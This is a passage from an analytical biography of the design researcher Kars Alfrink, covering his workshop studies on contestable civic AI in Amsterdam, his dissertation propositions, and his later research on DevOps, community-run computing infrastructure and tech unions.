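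Alfrink and his co-authors identified nine main mechanisms in the designs, four from the infographic and five added by the designers. They linked four of the nine to the Arena metaphor and the other five to two competing metaphors, the Black Box and the Sovereign. In the Black Box, AI is an opaque machine that needs explaining. In the Sovereign, it is a benevolent ruler that can coordinate people who fail to coordinate themselves. The counts in the table include designs that touch on a mechanism only briefly.

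| Mechanism | What designers proposed | Designs (of 10) | Metaphor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive controls | Civil servants can adjust a score, and residents can correct their data | 4 | Arena |
| Intervention requests | Residents can object online or at a staffed desk | 7 | Arena |
| Differential treatment (new) | Penalties depend on the scale of the violation and the host's intentions | 4 | Arena |
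| Input data revisions (new) | The city checks reports for bias and adds other data | 5 | Arena |
| Explanations | Residents learn which data and procedure led to a decision | 6 | Black Box |
| Tools for scrutiny | A public dashboard shows how the system performs | 7 | Black Box |
| Proactive notifications (new) | Residents hear when somebody reports them or an investigation begins | 4 | Black Box |
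| Annual assessments (new) | The city scores residents every year and sends them the result | 2 | Sovereign |
| Incentives for social behaviour (new) | Hosts see the harm to their neighbourhood or share their income with it | 3 | Sovereign |

Alfrink and his co-authors put explanations and tools for scrutiny under the Black Box rather than the Arena, even though both were in the infographic. They did so because most designs offered only facts about the data and the procedure. The designs rarely included the justification that the framework also requires.

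The annual assessment is meant to help hosts. One designer thought many of them did not know the rules, and a yearly letter would warn them before they were fined. But the city would then score people nobody had reported, and they could not opt out. Alfrink and his co-authors call this autocratic and paternalistic. They conclude that designers should oppose the Sovereign, regard the Black Box as insufficient and embrace the Arena.

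They also judge the Arena "suitably generative", since it accounts for four of the nine mechanisms. The workshops give that claim little support. All 18 designers had just heard a talk about the Arena and had the infographic in front of them, and no comparison group did the task without these. Nobody measured whether the designs were more contestable than they would have been without the Arena. The authors did the sorting themselves and call the two rival metaphors their "best assumptions" about what the designers had in mind. They disclose that they favour contestability and had worked with some of the participants before.

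Some of the sorting is debatable. The paper assigns notifications to the Black Box because the resident merely receives a message, but in one of the designs the notification sounds much like an arena. The resident begins to dispute the report there, and the message includes a way to make amends to the neighbour, after which the city drops the case.

The evidence that designers drift back towards transparency is stronger, because it runs against what the authors hoped to find. Even professionals who had just had the difference explained to them did this. The designers also neglected most of the loops that the camera-car study had found inadequate. Only two designs included monitoring of appeals, and only partly. The same was true of citizen participation in policy. Like the city, the designers mostly thought about individual residents and their individual cases.

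### Objections and uptake

Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, argue that people need ways to contest AI decisions collectively when those decisions do not serve the public interest. Their argument is about AI governance in general and is not a criticism of Alfrink, but most of the workshop designs would not meet this need. Alfrink's own models come closer, since the framework lets groups appeal together and the third and fifth loops concern policy.

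The civil servants objected more directly that contestability favours assertive people and costs more than the city can afford. In the conclusion to his dissertation, Alfrink answers the first objection by relying less on individual citizens. He wants cities to give elected politicians the knowledge, time and resources to oversee public AI, and says that citizens should refuse to be made responsible for checking whether it is safe. On cost, he argues that if proper appeals cost more than automation saves, the city should reconsider using AI for the task. This answer is consistent, but it will not help an official whose system is already running and whose budget is fixed.

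In both studies, Alfrink did not specifically recruit people affected by the systems, such as drivers with a wrongful fine or hosts whom a neighbour had reported. He acknowledges that his participants were mostly well-off and highly educated, that he worked with them only briefly, and that the designers in each workshop were colleagues with a similar outlook. He writes that research inspired by agonism should "seek out controversy rather than avoid it".

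The two studies do not report that Amsterdam adopted anything from the film or the workshops. The parking system's human review and objection website already existed when Alfrink interviewed the civil servants. The 2025 paper *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* presents the Arena as a metaphor that can guide the design of contestable AI.

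## The defence, the postdoctoral post and a turn to infrastructure, 2024 to 2026

Alfrink defended his dissertation on 23 May 2024. According to TU Delft's *PhD thesis defence Kars Alfrink* (2024), he first gave a talk for a general audience. The committee included the responsible AI researcher Virginia Dignum, the philosopher of technology Ibo van de Poel and the interaction designer Jonas Löwgren. The next month, Alfrink introduced himself on his blog as "a freshly minted doctor" (excerpted in ooh.directory's *Leapfroglog*).

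Alfrink also had to defend a page of ten propositions, short claims that his supervisors had approved as "opposable and defendable". He marked two as coming from the dissertation. They are that transparency is insufficient for understanding AI systems and that disputes can help to improve them. The others range more widely, and the last, quoted from another scholar, is that anyone tired of *agōn*, the Greek word for a contest, is tired of life. The page contains no arguments, so readers have to look for his reasons in his other writing.

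### Distrust, democracy and prediction

Alfrink's first two propositions are that governments cannot be trusted around AI and that distrust of AI is productive. In his opinion article nine months earlier, he had presented contestability as a way to make government AI trustworthy. The two positions are compatible if trust is something a government has to keep earning. He argues in his dissertation that experts cannot win trust by explaining things better, and that people trust systems that work reliably and that they have some power to control.

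He also gives reasons to doubt that governments will behave well unprompted. Automation sometimes weakens people's legal protection and leaves them to prove their innocence. His example is a 2023 scandal over biased fraud detection at an agency of the Dutch education ministry. He borrows the term "agency laundering" from Rubel and colleagues to describe how organisations blame software for their own decisions. He sees distrust as useful because suspicious people look for faults, which operators can then correct.

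This supports a weaker claim than the proposition, namely that governments sometimes misuse AI and have motives to hide it. But Amsterdam did correct its camera-car procedure by adding human review.

Another proposition, that AI is governed most responsibly "through democracy itself", seems to conflict with distrust of governments. Alfrink's dissertation suggests resolving this by distinguishing the executive, which uses AI, from elected representatives, who should scrutinise that use. He thinks much research on public participation in AI overlooks these representatives. Some of it concerns private platforms, some comes from countries whose institutions have decayed, and some reflects the researchers' own suspicion of institutions. He warns that direct participation excludes many people, that powerful actors can co-opt it, and that its results can be arbitrary if nothing limits what participants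 may decide. For these reasons, he calls for stronger elected oversight, though he also thinks people's councils are worth exploring.

The most contentious proposition is that initiatives to improve our ability to predict the social consequences of AI are "ineffectual and unproductive". Alfrink comes closest to arguing for it in the dissertation when he briefly discusses David Collingridge, who wrote about the social control of technology. Collingridge held that people make decisions about new technologies without knowing their effects, so they should keep watching for errors and make reversible decisions whenever possible. Alfrink's advice that governments choose reversible technology follows the same reasoning.

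Collingridge's position, as Alfrink reports it, is milder than the proposition. He objected to anticipating errors "to the exclusion of other measures", which leaves room for some anticipation. There are good reasons to want it:

- Reversal comes after the harm. A city can refund a fine, but it cannot undo an inspection of somebody's home.
- Large systems can harm many people before anyone notices. A fraud model used by the French social security service covers 13 million households and flags 100,000 a year for detailed investigation.
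- Some faults are detectable without forecasting how society will change. Developers can test a model on old cases to see whether it flags one group more often than another.
- Choosing a reversible technology is itself a prediction, since somebody has to judge beforehand what it would cost to change course.

Alfrink's framework also includes advance safeguards, such as trying to foresee harm and seeking certification. The proposition contradicts the framework if it covers all attempts at foresight. But it may apply only to programmes that promise better forecasts, in which case a city could still run checks using what it already knows. This narrower reading is more defensible and closer to Collingridge.

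### Postdoctoral work and DevOps

Alfrink stayed at Delft as a postdoctoral researcher on contestable AI. His TU Delft staff profile does not date the appointment, but *From Stem to Stern* (Balayn, Pi and colleagues, 2024), a paper he co-wrote, lists him in the university's Human-Centred Artificial Intelligence group. The paper is about contestability along AI value chains, the series of organisations that supply and use the parts of an AI system. His earlier studies had mostly looked at the city, the last link in the chain.

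TU Delft also calls him an educator, although his documented teaching work from this period is about methods rather than particular courses. In June 2024, he and Hosana Morales Ornelas ran a workshop at the university on the challenges of teaching AI. A year later, he gave an online talk on designing learning experiences after ChatGPT, according to *Presentations*, a list of his talks.

His main new topic after the defence was DevOps, a way of working in which the people who build software also help run it and release small changes often. He spoke about DevOps as a route to more democratic AI at a conference in Tilburg in July 2024, and about DevOps practices as "sites for AI contestability" in Utrecht in April 2025.

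The idea follows from two problems that Alfrink describes in his dissertation. Cities usually handle complaints in a separate department, mainly to comply with the law, so developers may never learn what people complained about. When a pilot succeeds, cities also tend to transfer it completely from the innovation department to the department that will use it, and the people who understand the system leave. He proposes that designers stay on as "stewards". He also adopts Vaccaro and colleagues' proposal that appeals run "in band", through the same channel as the decision, so that the person and the system can work towards a different result.

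With DevOps, a team could list a wrongful parking fine as a fault alongside software crashes and fix the cause in its next release. But with frequent releases, the city may have replaced the version that made the decision by the time somebody appeals, so it would need to keep records of every version. It is also unclear whether busy developers would prioritise citizens' complaints. In his dissertation, Alfrink says that research still needs to follow a system through its whole life cycle.

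### What people need in order to object

Alfrink's doctoral studies had left out people contesting decisions about themselves. Mireia Yurrita Semperena, who worked with him on the Agonistic Arena paper, made decision subjects the focus of her own doctorate at Delft. In *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems*, Yurrita Semperena (2025) returned to the detection of illegal holiday rentals in an interview study. It is unclear whether Alfrink had any part in the interviews.

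She grouped the results under three themes: cooperation in making sense of a decision, social support in contesting it, and distributed responsibility. People's ability to object depended on their dealings with others, such as front-line officials and third parties who could help. This is a problem for designs that give a resident an explanation and an online form but no further help. Most of the designs in Alfrink's workshops were roughly of this kind.

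Yurrita Semperena also ran a large online experiment on the right to contest automated decisions under European data protection law. Explanations and appeals made people see the process as fairer. The experiment did not show that human oversight had the same effect, but a later study found that human intervention helped too. In that study, people's views also depended on who made the decision, the type of model and the source of the data.

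These results are encouraging for Alfrink's framework, but they measure whether people perceive a process as fair. An agency could improve that perception with an appeal procedure that almost never changes a decision.

For the other collaboration, *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues, including Alfrink, interviewed 14 experts in the regulation and design of AI about how explainability relates to contestability. Each online interview took about 90 minutes and had three parts. The experts first sorted 40 cards, with phrases such as "Requesting new decisions", into categories of their own. They then advised a fictional benefit claimant whom an algorithm had flagged for fraud, and the agency that used the algorithm, in a case based on the French fraud model. Finally, they commented on a map of the academic literature.

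The experts distinguished explanations of how a system works from explanations that justify it, courts from other channels for disputes, and individual from collective action. They added that explanations and appeals are ineffective if the policy behind the system is flawed. A claimant may get an accurate explanation of a bad rule, and an appeal will only confirm that the agency applied the rule correctly.

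Schmude and colleagues conclude that putting these principles into practice takes a lot of translation: deciding who interprets the law, reconciling legal requirements with what designers and users do, and getting different disciplines to work together. They note that European rules give little guidance on turning legal rights into system requirements and that courts could not handle a dispute over every decision.

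Much will therefore depend on procedures outside the courts. Alfrink had found in his dissertation that Dutch citizens can usually talk to a person when they ask a simple question, and that a judge will hear both sides of a formal appeal, but that there is little opportunity for dialogue in between. He suggested mediation to fill this gap.

The experts' agreement with Alfrink is weaker confirmation than it looks. The team drew the cards from existing research, apparently including his own workshop study, so the cards already contained some of his categories. However, the experts could add cards, and their warning about flawed policy concerns more than the design of appeals.

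### People's Compute

Alfrink set out a new research agenda in a 2025 preprint, *People's Compute* ("compute" is shorthand for the computing power that AI needs). He argues that making individual applications contestable is not enough to protect human autonomy, and he proposes three changes of direction.

Alfrink's three Amsterdam cases were all applications. Infrastructure, such as data centres, determines which applications are possible. A resident may win an appeal and the city may retrain its model, but neither has much say over what a cloud company charges or builds next.

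In his dissertation, Alfrink defined autonomy as a person's ability to govern themselves, which meant holding their own beliefs and values and being able to act on them. He now wants designers to work for groups that govern technology together. The 2022 framework already allowed groups to appeal, but they still had to ask someone else to change the system.

Alfrink had been moving from idealism to realism for some time. An idealist in this sense starts from principles such as fairness and asks how to apply them, while a realist starts from existing power relations. One of his propositions was that researchers should observe existing conflicts closely before imposing a framework of values on them. In the conclusion to his dissertation, he complained that design ethics neglects "who does what to whom for whose benefit", and he counted himself among the designers who had neglected it.

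*People's Compute* gives designers the role of "embedded accomplices", who work inside a community and help it become able to run its own technology. Alfrink presents this as an alternative to both neoliberal technocracy and populist "anti-politics", which he had linked to the Black Box and the Sovereign, respectively, in his work on metaphors. He places the agenda in a period of growing "technological sovereigntism", broadly the wish of states to control their own technology. A national data centre would satisfy that wish without giving the public more say.

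The agenda extends the doctorate more than it contradicts it. Near the end of his dissertation, Alfrink wrote that the dominant way of doing AI needs computing power that only a handful of corporations have and depends on poorly treated workers. As one of three suggestions for future research, he called for methods that use fewer resources and allow more democratic control. By April 2025, he described this on his home page as his current work.

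The larger change is that communities in *People's Compute* run some of the infrastructure themselves, whereas in the doctorate citizens object and a public body responds. This brings back the problems he had raised about direct participation. The people with the time and confidence to help run a data centre are likely to be the same people who already report stray rubbish, and a community can overrule its minorities as a city can, so community ownership would need contestability too.

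### Unions and democratic machines

In *Embodied AI and Collective Power*, an essay for the design network ThingsCon, Alfrink (2025) applied similar ideas to "generative things", physical objects with built-in AI that can produce new responses and adapt to their surroundings. His examples are the Humane Pin, a wearable device with a $24 monthly subscription that had failed commercially by 2025, and the Rabbit r1, which collects usage data to improve its software. In his view, both turn everyday moments into something a company can sell and make their owners dependent on that company's infrastructure.

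His diagnosis comes from the political theorist James Muldoon, who objects less to surveillance itself than to platforms profiting from data that users produce, without paying them or giving them a say in how the platforms run. In Muldoon's remedy, technology workers resist through organising and strikes, governments regulate, and people "recode", or build democratic alternatives. Each part is supposed to help the others. For example, strikes build support for regulation, and regulation makes room for alternatives.

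Alfrink's stock answer to the power of large technology companies is to democratise workplaces and "socialize the data centers". He admits that this no longer quite satisfies him because it leaves out what designers should do. He considers three design activities that Löwgren and Erik Stolterman identify. Designers frame problems, so they could present an AI device as a public utility rather than a personal assistant. They make things, so they could build prototypes that let people experience a shared device. They also write specifications, and here Alfrink wants them to stay involved as a community keeps changing the system.

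He offers two starting points. One is a device that its community can inspect, reprogramme or vote to switch off. The other helps a group deliberate, for example about how to divide resources. The essay includes no working example of either.

Alfrink doubts that designers can do much of this alone, because commercial interests dominate their work. He recommends unions, professional associations and grassroots networks, and singles out the Tech Workers Coalition, which is open to everyone who works in technology. Members can vote, the organisation is accountable to them rather than to outside funders, and it can outlast a single project. His earlier group, Tech Solidarity NL, was also based on collective action.

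Alfrink expects community-controlled AI to have fewer resources than corporate platforms, and he thinks keeping designers working together for years may be even harder, since they are used to working as individuals. Whether the approach can shift control to the public "remains an open question", but he defends it as more realistic than relying on designers' good intentions. That is an easy standard to meet. Regulation is the more serious competitor, because a law can bind a company whether or not a community has built an alternative. Muldoon includes regulation in his scheme but treats corporate influence over regulators as a limit on it, and Alfrink says little about how designers might help there.

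### Talks and last known position

Alfrink took these ideas to several audiences. According to *Presentations*, he lectured to the Dutch advisory board on open government in The Hague in March 2025 and presented *People's Compute* at Goldsmiths in London that September. In November he spoke outside the public sector, to designers of business software, about AI tools for work that "empower users".

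With Fieke Jansen and two others, he then ran a workshop on "community AI" in Amsterdam in December 2025 and another on "community computing" in Utrecht on 27 March 2026. Two days before the Utrecht workshop, he gave a talk titled "Designing AI for Autonomy as a Political Project" at a seminar on AI and algorithms held by the Dutch Data Protection Authority, the national privacy regulator.

Alfrink has no known public position on catastrophic risk from AI or on the alignment of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. The Utrecht workshop is his last documented public activity as of December 2026. The last dated evidence for his post at TU Delft is the ThingsCon essay of June 2025, which described him as a postdoctoral researcher there.
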